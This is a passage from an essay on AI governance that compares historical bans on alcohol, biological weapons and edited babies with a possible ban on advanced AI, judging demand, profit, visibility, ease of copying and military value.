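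Maas's main warning is that people who estimate a ban's chances from the examples they remember will probably guess too low. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but weapons that were cancelled before they were built are little known, and their files may not be public. People also tend to explain away successful restraint by saying that the technology would never have worked.

The list is also biased, but in the opposite direction. Maas looked for cases of restraint, and there is no matching count of the dangerous technologies that people built as soon as they could. Many of the projects he lists ended because they were expensive or lost a bureaucratic fight, not because of a law. He describes the research as unfinished and doesn't argue that restraint on AI would be easy. Past projects were often easier to drop because one institution controlled them, or because they needed long, uncertain development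 with nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies have products to sell at every stage.

*If Anyone Builds It* points out that American states require a licence to cut hair, and that private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. It also argues, with regret, that regulation all but destroyed the American nuclear power industry. This example shows that a rich country can hold back a profitable technology. But other countries went on building reactors, which didn't harm Americans in the way a foreign superintelligence might.

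### How AI compares

The table sets the three cases beside AI. The last column says whether each feature makes an AI ban easier or harder to keep.

| Feature | Alcohol | Biological weapons | Cloned or edited babies | AI | Effect on an AI ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Millions of drinkers | A few governments | Very few parents | Hundreds of millions use existing models; nobody yet uses superintelligence | Harder for existing models, easier for superintelligence |
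| Profit | Very high, legal or not | Almost none | Low so far | Very high | Harder |
| Visibility | Breweries obvious, home stills hidden | Hidden in civilian plants | Hidden in a clinic | Large training sites obvious, their purpose less so; running models easy to hide | Easier for training, harder for running |
| Ease of copying | Simple recipe, but every bottle takes ingredients | Germs multiply; weapons take expertise | Known methods, but each attempt takes skill and eggs | Weights copy perfectly in minutes or hours | Harder once a model exists |
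| Military value | None | Disputed | None | High | Harder |

Alcohol prohibition is a limited guide to how people would meet their demand for AI under a ban. When breweries closed, drinkers could make their own alcohol from sugar and yeast, but chatbot users would need a model that somebody had already published.

The liquor trade drew criminals because they could profit by selling a few bottles at a time to strangers for cash. A company that spends billions of dollars on a training run needs a great many customers to earn it back, and can hardly serve them in secret. A company with high profits is therefore more likely to spend them on lobbying and moving abroad than on an underground frontier laboratory. Someone selling access to a stolen or published model would be much more like a bootlegger.

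The Soviet biological weapons program is the best warning of how hard violations can be to detect. Biopreparat had dozens of sites, but foreign governments misjudged it because they could not tell what happened inside them. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would get some help from tracking electricity use and chip sales, which had no real equivalent in biology.

Nothing banned in the older cases is nearly as easy to copy as an AI model. When police poured a barrel of whiskey into the gutter, it was gone. Germs are the closest, since a small sample can start a new stock, and Davis was still asking in 1999 what had happened to the Soviet seed cultures. But someone who steals a culture still needs people who know how to turn it into a weapon, whereas a copied model keeps all its abilities and needs only chips to run.

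The United States could safely give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious substitute if a rival kept developing it. The two cases would be more alike if superintelligence could not be controlled, because it could then harm the country that built it, just as a contagious disease can spread back to the army that released it. Governments that believed this would have a selfish reason to keep a ban, as they have had with plague and smallpox, although the Soviet Union still prepared to use both as weapons.
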